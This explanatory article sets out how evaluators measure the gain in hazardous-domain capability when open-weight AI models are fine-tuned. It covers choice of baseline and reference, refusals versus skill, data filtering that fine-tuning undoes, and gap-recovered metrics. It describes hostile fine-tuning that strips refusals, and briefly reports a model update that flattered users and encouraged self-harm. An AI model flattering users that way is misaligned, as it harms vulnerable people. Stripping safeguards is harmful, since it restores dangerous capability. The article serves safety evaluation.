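# Measuring how much fine-tuning raises an AI model's capability on hazardous-domain tasks

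## What is measured, and why

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model to draft contracts better. Similarly, fine-tuning in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity can make a model better at tasks that bear on weapons or computer attacks. Developers and evaluators sometimes do this training themselves to learn how capable the model could become if others fine-tuned it. They compare the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original model, and usually with those of a stronger model as well.

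### Why the released version is a starting point

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pre-training, the long first stage of training, sets these weights using an enormous body of text. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts contributed to. Fine-tuning starts with the finished weights and adjusts them, so people who could never have built the model can still fine-tune it.

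Whether outsiders can do this freely depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send it requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and train it further. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", because the developer may withhold the training code and data. Much of the appeal is being able to change the model. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let researchers study a model independently and let small communities adapt it to languages that the big developers neglect.

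That freedom also makes a release final. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. A hosting site can take down its copy of a model, which stops some casual users, but copies elsewhere keep working.

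Testing a model as released covers only one of the many versions that may eventually exist. For a closed model, that is often the version that matters, because the developer decides what people can use. Some developers offer fine-tuning of closed models as a service, but they can monitor what customers do with it and withdraw it. With open weights, the developer cannot control later versions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore includes fine-tuning in the testing of models whose weights will be released.

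Few developers seem to have measured how much fine-tuning raises their models' hazardous capabilities. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models contain no results for modified versions. The only frontier release they knew of with published tests of hostile fine-tuning was gpt-oss, which OpenAI examined in a 2025 study before releasing it. The question has become more pressing as open models have caught up, because a modest gain from fine-tuning matters more when a model is months behind closed ones than when it is years behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched a closed model only four months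 older.

Even a test that includes fine-tuning does not establish the most a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's full capability as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, because techniques keep improving. If fine-tuning adds little, the safe conclusion is only that one team gained little with its own methods and budget.

### The models compared

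The baseline model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards. The reference model is a stronger model, usually a frontier one, used for comparison. Evaluators run all three on the same test. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right.

As an invented example, suppose a test has 100 harmless technical questions. The baseline model scores 42, the fine-tuned model 60 and the reference model 75.

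The gain is how much the training added to the baseline score, here 18 points. It is hard to interpret alone, because 18 points could be most of the way to the frontier or a small step towards it. That depends on the gap, which is the distance from the baseline to the reference, here 33 points.

The remaining comparison, between the fine-tuned model and the reference model, bears most directly on a release decision. It shows whether someone who downloads the weights and trains them further could get a model comparable to the stronger reference model. If experts have already judged the reference model to be below some threshold of concern, and the fine-tuned model scores lower, then the fine-tuned model is probably below the threshold too. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, using its closed model o3 as the reference.

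That argument works in only one direction. A fine-tuned model that outscores a harmless reference model is not necessarily dangerous, since the threshold may lie far above both. The argument also depends on the test covering the skills that matter for the threshold. If it does not, a model could score below the reference on every question and still be the more dangerous of the two.

### Willingness and skill

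Developers train most models to refuse requests that look harmful. Ordinary scoring counts a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer, so a score on hazardous material depends on both how often the model answers and how good its answers are. "Willingness" here means how often the model answers and implies nothing about motives.

Suppose a baseline model refuses 30 of 100 test questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. After fine-tuning, it refuses none and answers 60 of the 100 correctly. Its score has risen from 42 to 60 points, but the model may be no better at the subject than before, because its accuracy on the questions it answered is 60 per cent in both cases.

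The refused questions need not resemble the ones the baseline model answered. Models tend to refuse what looks most dangerous, and on a technical test those could well be the harder questions. If the baseline model would have got only 9 of the 30 refused questions right, its score without refusals would have been 51. Of the 18-point gain, 9 points would then come from answering more questions and 9 from answering better. The published totals, 42 and 60, would be the same whether the gain came partly or entirely from answering more questions. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to measure how the baseline model scores without refusals.

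*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to comply. That score therefore gives almost no information about what the model could do. The paper attributes the gains after fine-tuning partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill.

Testers can also vary the safeguards and leave the underlying model unchanged. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model that share the same weights but have different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. On one set of requests, an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. A score based on correct answers would have fallen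 to zero between these two variants, whether or not the model's knowledge had changed.

OpenAI's policy calls for its own capability tests to use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This is surely right for open weights, because the tests are meant to show what a determined user could obtain from the downloaded weights, and refusals are a poor guide to that. Refusals still matter in practice, since they deter people who lack the skill or motive to get around them.

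### Three meanings of "uplift"

In writing on AI risk, "uplift" can mean that a model scores higher than another model on a test, that a person performs better with the model than without it, or that an attack has become more likely or would do more damage. Fine-tuning evaluations measure the change in a model's score. Establishing how that change affects people or the world requires other evidence.

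*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "uplift" for effects on people. It defines "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The paper calls for at least three conditions to measure this: people working alone with search engines and other ordinary resources, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. A fine-tuning evaluation covers only the AI-alone condition, for two or three different models. Because it has no human participants, it cannot show whether a novice would understand the improved answers, notice the wrong ones, or have found the same material with a search engine. A model with an unremarkable score could also help a beginner a good deal if it is patient and explains well. Trials with human participants are designed to settle these questions,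 and the paper lists fine-tuning among the factors that such trials should specify in advance.

A person made more capable by a model still faces other obstacles to causing harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. The added risk also depends on what is already available. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. By this definition, a model that matches one already free to download adds little risk, however high it scores. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can accumulate over many releases into a large one, even if each release looked acceptable at the time.

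### The threshold behind the tests

Developers run these tests to inform decisions, which usually refer to a threshold set in advance. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level of biological and chemical capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done otherwise, which OpenAI defines as what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats falls under a higher level, "Critical". The wording of the "High" level dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats it as the middle of three tiers.

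The definition concerns what a person can do with the model, but a fine-tuning test measures the model by itself. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests as proxies for the threshold and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores with other evidence, which may include expert opinions and third-party studies. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but that a high score does not establish that it has. If the tests are sound, low scores after a serious attempt at fine-tuning are thus more informative than high ones.

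Because the standard's reference date is fixed at 2021, the standard does not rise as better tools become common. A model can therefore reach "High" even when another model of equal ability is already free to download, in which case its marginal risk might be small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore separates the question of whether hostile fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" from the question of whether its release would advance what open models can do in biology.

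If a closed model reaches "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before deploying it. Many of the usual safeguards do not work on a downloaded model. For example, users can switch off request filters, and the developer can no longer monitor accounts. A finding of "High" for an open-weight model would therefore almost settle whether to release it.

### Who runs the tests

The developer is best placed to measure this before a release. It has the weights, the computing power and the people who trained the model, and it can still change its release plans. It also has a stake in the result, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran some of the biology tests on gpt-oss. It also got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public release, and delivered preliminary findings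 after four days. An outside evaluator in this position works with the model versions and the time that the developer gives it.

Government institutes do similar work, sometimes on a tight schedule set by the developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI also compares open-weight models with the closed frontier on cybersecurity tasks, which measures the gap between baseline and reference. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that removing hazardous material from the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard, but not necessarily one that lasts under fine-tuning.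 Once weights are public, any competent group can run such tests without asking the developer, but the results come too late to affect the release.

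## Choosing the baseline and the reference model

The measured gain from fine-tuning depends on which version of the model the evaluator uses as the baseline. Suppose the released model refuses every question on a test and scores 0, a version that does not refuse scores 40, and the fine-tuned model scores 45. The gain is 45 points over the released model but only 5 over the non-refusing version.

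Both figures are correct. The 45 points include the effect of ending the refusals, while the 5 points are closer to what the training added to the model's skill. The choice of baseline also changes every figure calculated from it. If a reference model scores 60, the share of the gap recovered (the gain divided by the gap) is 75 per cent with the first baseline and 25 per cent with the second.

### Possible baselines

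The released model is the easiest baseline because anyone with the weights can repeat the test. It is also the right one for measuring how far a modified copy departs from what ordinary users have. A non-refusing version is better for measuring skill, but someone has to make it, and the changes that stop a model from refusing can also make it better or worse at the subject. One check is to run both versions on harmless questions from a neighbouring field, where neither refuses. If their scores differ, the 40 in the example is not a clean measure of the released model's skill. For a closed model, outsiders usually depend on the developer for a non-refusing version, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

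Many tests let a model search the web or run code, and these tools need the same care. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models that lacked certain dangerous knowledge, because their training data had been filtered, could still use such information when a search tool supplied it. Search can therefore provide some of the knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise add. Suppose search raises the non-refusing version's score from 40 to 52 and the fine-tuned model's score from 45 to 54. Fine-tuning then adds 5 points without search and 2 with it. An evaluator who gave search only to the fine-tuned model would report a gain of 14 points, although search alone adds 12 to the baseline.

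Fine-tuning can raise scores more with tools than without them if it makes the model better at using them. Running the baseline and the fine-tuned model with and without tools measures both gains. If the budget covers only one condition, the one with tools is usually more informative, since a determined user would have them. Both models should also get the same number of attempts, time limit and prompting effort. A fine-tuned model with ten attempts at each task will tend to beat a baseline with one, even if the training did nothing.

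The strictest comparison is with a control, a second copy of the baseline model that goes through the same amount of training but without the ingredient under test. To test whether specialist material in some field adds skill, the evaluator might train the control on equally long material in the same format from an unrelated field. Almost any fine-tuning can raise a score for reasons that have little to do with the subject. For instance, the model may learn to lay out its answers as the test requires or to write at greater length. If the control in the running example scored 44, only 1 of the 5 points would come from the specialist material.

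Controls roughly double the cost of training, and not every evaluator needs one. Someone who only wants to know how capable the model could become can use the score of 45 without knowing what caused it. Evaluators need the control when they want to explain the score, for example to help a developer decide whether to keep a particular kind of data from circulating.

### Checking that the training worked

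Learning the answer format may account for a good part of some large gains from fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless material. The smallest scored 19 per cent on a set of multiple-choice school science questions before fine-tuning and 69 per cent after. The questions typically have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A baseline below chance suggests that the scoring program could not read many of the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in format may have led them to underestimate performance. Some of the 49-point gain probably came from the model learning to reply with a single letter. Fine-tuning a control model to give single-letter answers in another subject would show how much of the gain came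 from format.

The paper mainly criticizes earlier research on whether fine-tuning makes models less safe, arguing that researchers chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily. Two studies could then disagree because one trained its models harder, and nobody could tell that this was the reason. The paper proposes that researchers first choose the settings that make the model good at some checkable task, as a practitioner would, and only then measure safety.

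Vishnubhotla and her co-authors, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used five training datasets. Four had answers that a program could check: school mathematics, school science, harder science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. The fifth was a general set of instructions and replies. They trained each model on each dataset under four settings, for five passes through the data, and tested it after every pass. The tests covered accuracy on the task, the coherence of the model's writing, and its responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts from existing safety benchmarks. They used the released model as the baseline throughout.

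Accuracy rose for nearly every model and task, but the safety results were much less consistent. Models that had learned to answer with one letter or word tended to answer unsafe prompts the same way. The main grader, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. One model's harmfulness rate rose from 7 to 36 per cent after training on the school science questions, and the paper attributes swings of this kind to incoherent replies and unreliable grading. In other cases the result depended on the benchmark. One model ended its mathematics training less harmful than its baseline on one set of unsafe prompts and more harmful on another. Results also depended on the grader. For the smallest model, the rate of harmful responses often fell while the rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose.

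The best argument for measuring capability comes from a test of a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. Ordinary training on mathematics problems raised one model's accuracy from 46 to 68 per cent. Among the versions trained with the safety-preserving method, the one with the fewest harmful responses reached only 50 per cent. A study that measured safety alone would have ranked this version first, although it missed most of the accuracy gain. The trade-off was avoidable here, since another version trained with the same method reached 68 per cent and was almost as safe.

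The same reasoning applies to tests of hazardous capability, which the paper does not cover. When an evaluator fine-tunes a model and finds no gain, either the model had little capability left to draw out or the training failed. Testing the model on a harmless task that the training should improve can help tell which happened. If the score on that task also does not improve, the lack of gain on the hazardous test is very weak evidence about how capable the model could become.

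The study tested only models with one to eight billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and used one broad method of fine-tuning, in English only. Its accuracy figures also treat the baseline and fine-tuned models differently. For each model and task, the paper reports the best of 20 trained versions (four settings, five passes), chosen by the same score it reports. The highest of 20 noisy scores is likely to be a little too high, and the baseline score was not selected this way. This hardly matters for a gain of 49 points, but it could matter for a gain of 3, which is what one model achieved on the yes-or-no questions. Choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes the problem.

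### Possible references

The reference is usually a closed frontier model, as o3 was for gpt-oss. Comparing the two models shows how close fine-tuning brings an open-weight model to the best that developers offer, provided that the reference model performs at its full ability. If an evaluator uses the ordinary public service, the reference model may refuse tasks, which lowers its score and makes the fine-tuned model look closer to the frontier than it is.

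A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes running one set of biology prompts repeatedly on models from ten developers. Most results were flat between October 6 and November 5, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. Comparing that model's October score with another model's November score could be badly wrong.

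Fine-tuning also makes the open-weight model a specialist, while the closed reference is usually still a generalist. Comparing them is fair if the evaluator wants to know whether people could do better by training a downloaded model than by using a closed model on sale, but it is not a fair test of underlying ability, because the closed model might improve with specialised training too. A comparison can also be biased against open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models without specially optimising the open ones, and says this probably understates their capability slightly.

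UK AISI gave the models the same limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Claude run would cover about 70 DeepSeek runs. Equal token limits make sense for comparing the models, but equal spending limits make more sense for comparing what two people with the same budget could do.

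Other open-weight models are the better reference for marginal risk, because people could use them if the release never happened. A comparison with the strongest closed models measures how far a model is from the frontier, and it can leave quite a different impression. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

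An evaluator who uses an older open-weight model as the reference should fine-tune that model too, because other people can. Suppose a new model scores 60 after fine-tuning, while the older one scores 45 as released and 57 after fine-tuning. The new release adds only 3 points. Comparing it with the older model as released would overstate the gain as 15 points.

What counts as an alternative also differs from person to person. Commey (2026) models this mathematically for release decisions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Suppose a release would give some group a capability worth q, and that without the release the group would find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so the release's expected contribution at that point is q × e^(−λt).

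Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the many separate people and organisations defending against attacks. After one year, the release adds about 39 per cent of q for these attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers with almost no other route, it adds nearly all of q. These rates are assumptions, and the model treats a substitute as either adequate or not. Still, under the formula, a single open-weight reference is hard to defend as everyone's alternative. Commey also ties adequacy to the task, since a model may be a good substitute for finding software flaws but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion unaided.

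When a developer has removed hazardous material from the training data, the most informative reference is the same kind of model trained on the unfiltered data. The difference between the two shows how much capability the filtering removed. A comparison with a frontier model could not show this, because a frontier model also differs in size, age and much else. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models from scratch after removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful capabilities, the margin by which accuracy exceeded random guessing fell by 33 per cent, while useful capabilities were preserved. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 per cent, a fall from 55 to 45 per cent would be a drop of that size.

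The twin also helps in interpreting a later fine-tune. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which UK AISI published in October, examined models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically release such models with open weights, and UK AISI notes that some have cited data filtering to justify this. Maiwald and colleagues filtered a category of proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on that category fell, performance on other proteins largely held up, and the effect grew with model size.

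Fine-tuning then restored the capability the models had lost. Larger models needed more resources to recover, but even the largest needed only a modest amount. The paper calls filtering moderately effective, but not durable against someone who has relevant data and some computing power. That is a serious weakness in a safeguard for open-weight models, even if it works against casual users. The result concerns specialised protein models, and language models may behave differently.

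Compared only with the filtered baseline, the fine-tuned model shows a gain that could be mistaken for a new capability. Comparing it with a model trained on unfiltered data shows that fine-tuning restored a capability filtering had removed, to the level the developer would have reached without filtering. This doesn't establish whether that level is dangerous. The comparison is also less reliable if the filtered and unfiltered models differ in other ways. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the developer must either train the filtered model on less data or replace the removed data with other material. Either way, the models differ in more than the hazardous content.

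The remaining reference is human experts, which is the most useful one for readers who don't have a sense of what 60 points on a test means. Some evaluators build the human comparison into the tasks. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Of the 70 tasks it used in July, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 8 were for experts with more than ten years in the field, and the other 44 fell in between. It also estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete a simulated attack of 32 steps. Judging difficulty this way is cheaper than having experts take the test, but less certain.

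Scores from real experts have their own biases. A model with web access can easily outscore a biologist who has half an hour and no search engine to answer questions outside a narrow speciality. How much experts are paid and how motivated they are also affect their scores. A fair comparison requires giving experts the tools and time they would have at work, and reporting which experts took part. Even then, experts and models tend to fail on different questions, so equal scores do not imply that one could replace the other.

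### How references go out of date

The best closed model will be a different one next year, while an expert with ten years' experience will be about as good as now. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 75. If a new closed model then scores 85, the shortfall grows from 15 points to 25. If other open-weight models reach 62, the fine-tuned model also stops adding anything to what is freely available. Both changes make the fine-tuned model look less worrying, though its own abilities haven't changed.

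Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this movement in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

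The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months in early 2026 on its own general index. Its figure for cybersecurity is larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, Barry reports that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

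The last two estimates come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that the cyber lag widened between July and October. The lag also varied by task within UK AISI's results. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short, specific tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that required long chains of steps. UK AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities, so an evaluator who needs a lag for biology or chemistry has to measure it separately.

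Open-weight models can become much more capable even while their lag behind closed models stays the same. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judges that the gap in cyber capability has "broadly held" since July. But closed models had made some of their largest jumps that spring, and by November an open-weight model performed comparably to a closed one from June on three new simulated networks. If the lag is constant, open-weight models match each jump by the leading closed models a few months later. Reporting only that a model is "five months behind" therefore tells readers little about how dangerous it is.

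These lags mostly describe models as their developers released them. Fine-tuning a model in a particular field could shorten the lag there, but only testing the fine-tuned model can show by how much. Evaluators should record the exact version of the reference model and the date of the run. When a new frontier model comes out, they can run the old and new references side by side to separate progress at the frontier from changes in the test. Open-weight references have a practical advantage here because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same model years later. The developer of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

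## Ways to express the gain

An evaluator has three scores for each task: W for the baseline model, F for the fine-tuned model and S for the reference model. Evaluators combine these scores in several ways, and the same result can look large in one form and small in another.

### Raw and relative gain

The raw gain is F − W, in points. It needs no reference model, so it stays the same when a better frontier model comes out. The average gain over a set of tasks also equals the gain in the average score. However, points are harder to gain on some parts of the scale than on others. A model that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however good the training is.

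The relative gain is the raw gain divided by the baseline score, (F − W) / W. A rise from 20 to 40 is a relative gain of 100 per cent, and a rise from 50 to 60 is a relative gain of 20 per cent. Relative gains are easy to grasp ("the score doubled"), but a low baseline inflates them badly. On a test of 100 questions, going from 1 right answer to 4 is a relative gain of 300 per cent. The relative gain is undefined if the baseline is zero, as it was for the released gpt-oss model on the biology test it refused to answer.

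The size of a relative gain also depends on whether the evaluator counts right answers or wrong ones. A model that goes from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy gives 5.6 per cent more right answers and half as many wrong ones. The fall in errors can be the more useful figure when a job has many steps. Suppose a job takes ten independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 35 per cent of such jobs, while a model with 95 per cent accuracy per step finishes about 60 per cent.

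The relative gain on a multiple-choice test also depends on whether the score expected from guessing is subtracted first. On a four-option test, where guessing yields 25 per cent on average, a rise from 40 to 55 per cent is a relative gain of 37.5 per cent, but the margin above guessing doubles from 15 to 30 points. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used this margin to report the effect of data filtering.

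Switching between differences and ratios can change a study's conclusion. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) examined 240 pairs of subject fields in which a model was better at one field than the other, and checked whether a further round of fine-tuning, meant to compensate, had narrowed the gaps. None of the gaps met the requirement to shrink by at least 5 points when measured as a difference, but 30 met the requirement to close by at least 10 per cent when measured as a ratio. For example, if the weaker field rose from 20 to 40 and the stronger from 40 to 60, the difference would stay at 20 points but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

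One threshold is stricter than the other, so the choice of metric may not explain the whole contrast. The researchers also calculated how many gaps would have narrowed enough if the same gains had been spread randomly across the fields. About 14 would have met the points threshold and about 78 the ratio threshold, so the fine-tuning did worse than chance on both measures. Comparing the observed count with a chance count measured the same way is much less sensitive to the choice of metric than reporting the observed count alone.

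### The share of the gap recovered

Neither the raw nor the relative gain uses the reference model. The share of the gap recovered does:

share = (F − W) / (S − W)

The share is the gain divided by the gap. A share of 0 means fine-tuning left the score unchanged, and a share of 100 per cent means the fine-tuned model matched the reference.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure as "performance gap recovered", or PGR, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were studying at OpenAI how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. First they trained the small model on correct answers and recorded its score. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another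 copy of the large model on correct labels and called its score the "strong ceiling". A PGR of 0 meant that the large model trained on the small model's labels scored no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 meant that it reached the strong ceiling.

Evaluations of hazardous capability use the same formula with different models. Burns and colleagues took F and S from the same large model trained on different labels, and W from a smaller model. In a fine-tuning evaluation, W and F come from the same model before and after training, and S comes from a different model.

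This changes what 100 per cent means. The strong ceiling was meant to represent everything the large model knew about the task, so it was roughly a limit. When Burns and colleagues tried an extra training step that also improved models trained on correct labels, they gave the ceiling model the same step to keep the comparison fair. The reference in a fine-tuning evaluation is the score of another model, usually one without specialised training, so it is not odd for a fine-tuned model to exceed it.

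Zero also changes meaning, and the newer use is easier to interpret. In PGR, zero is the supervisor's score, so a model that beats its supervisor can have a positive PGR even if fine-tuning made it worse. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, a large model trained by a very weak supervisor did end up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning evaluation, zero is the model's own score before fine-tuning. As long as the reference is ahead of this baseline, a positive share always means that the score went up.

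Researchers still use the original version of PGR, so readers need to check which version a paper means. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days on a pair of small models, and that a group of AI agents had then raised it to 0.97. At 0.97, the larger model did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. In a fine-tuning evaluation, the same score would mean that the fine-tuned model had almost caught up with a stronger one.

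The share's mathematical advantage over the relative gain is that it does not depend on the units. If an evaluator counts errors instead of right answers, or subtracts the points that guessing would earn, the gain and the gap change by the same factor, so the share stays the same. If the reference is a perfect model, with S at 100, the share becomes (F − W) / (100 − W), which is the proportion of the baseline's errors that fine-tuning removed. For the model that went from 90 to 95, that is 50 per cent.

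### Four tasks worked through

The table uses invented scores on four unnamed harmless tasks. The last row shows each model's average score, and the row's other values are calculated from those averages.

| Task | Baseline (W) | Reference (S) | Fine-tuned (F) | Raw gain | Relative gain | Gap | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100% | 40 | 50% |
| B | 50 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 25% |
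| C | 70 | 75 | 80 | 10 | 14% | 5 | 200% |
| D | 30 | 80 | 25 | −5 | −17% | 50 | −10% |
| Average scores | 42.5 | 76.25 | 51.25 | 8.75 | 21% | 33.75 | 26% |

Tasks B and C both have a raw gain of 10 points, but their shares are 25 and 200 per cent. Task A has the largest relative gain and C the third largest, but C has by far the largest share.

On task D the share is negative because the fine-tuned model did worse than the baseline. This is not rare, since training a model on one thing can damage its performance on another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports an example from the original setting. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline scored 64.91, the ceiling scored 89.91, and a model trained with one method scored 62.22. The loss of 2.69 points over a gap of 25 gives a share of −10.76 per cent.

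On task C the share exceeds 100 per cent because the fine-tuned model beat the reference by 5 points. That is a modest lead, and "200 per cent of the gap" makes it sound much bigger. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrepancies are Virtue* that the measure usually falls between 0 and 1 in its original setting, so shares above 100 per cent are less expected there. They can still occur, because the strong ceiling is only the measured score of one trained model, and another version can beat it through better training or luck.

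### Small gaps

Each additional point on a task raises the share by 1 divided by the gap. On task D, where the gap is 50, that is 2 percentage points. It is 2.5 on tasks A and B and 20 on task C.

Changes in the reference score have an even stranger effect on C. If the reference had scored 71 instead of 75, the fine-tuned model's 10-point gain would have been 1,000 per cent of the gap. At 70, C would be undefined because the formula divides by zero, and at 69 it would be −1,000 per cent. Ordinary noise in the reference model's score could therefore move C from a large positive value to a large negative one.

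A published case from mathematics shows the distortion with real scores. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used PGR in its original sense to compare a conventional way of training a large model with their own method. On a test of school-level problems, their method raised the score from 75.2 to 81.5, an improvement of 6.3 points, and the share went from 7 to 120 per cent, a rise of 113 points. On a harder test, the score went from 27.2 to 35.2, an improvement of 8.0 points, but the share rose by only 85 points, from 36 to 121 per cent. The larger improvement produced the smaller rise because the gap between baseline and ceiling was 9.4 points on the harder test and only 5.56 on the easier one. (The paper's text gives the lower score on the harder test as 18.2, but its tables give 27.2, and only that figure fits the reported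 share.)

The same paper has an even clearer pair of results from a different family of models. On the school-level problems, an improvement of 10.55 points raised the share by 39 points. On the harder test, an improvement of 5.0 points raised it by 61 points. Ranking these results by share would suggest that the method helped more on the harder test, although it added less than half as many points there.

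Shi and colleagues recognised that a small gap could make their figures unreliable, since the harder test had only 500 questions. For the second family of models, the baseline got 57 right and the ceiling 98, a gap of 41, so each additional right answer added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered. To check their figures, they also ran 13 trained versions on about 5,000 questions. One version's share fell from 119.5 per cent on the short test to 98.5 per cent on the long one, and the number of versions above 100 per cent fell from seven to three.

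They concluded that the short test was representative enough. That seems fair for the broad result, since most versions still recovered more than three-quarters of the gap. But the short test is not good enough to show whether a particular model has overtaken its reference, which is often what an evaluator in a hazardous field wants to know.

Dividing by the gap also magnifies the statistical uncertainty, and a smaller gap magnifies it more. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where the gap was about 21 points, an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 became a share of 0.421 ± 0.042.

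### When the baseline beats the reference

If the baseline scores higher than the reference, the gap is negative and the share is no longer meaningful. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) call the metric invalid in this case and leave those cells of their results table blank.

The published scores show why. On one test of common-sense reasoning, the baseline scored 89.4 and the ceiling 89.1. One fine-tuned model scored 90.0, better than both, but the formula would give it a share of −200 per cent. Another scored 86.6, worse than both, and would get about +930 per cent.

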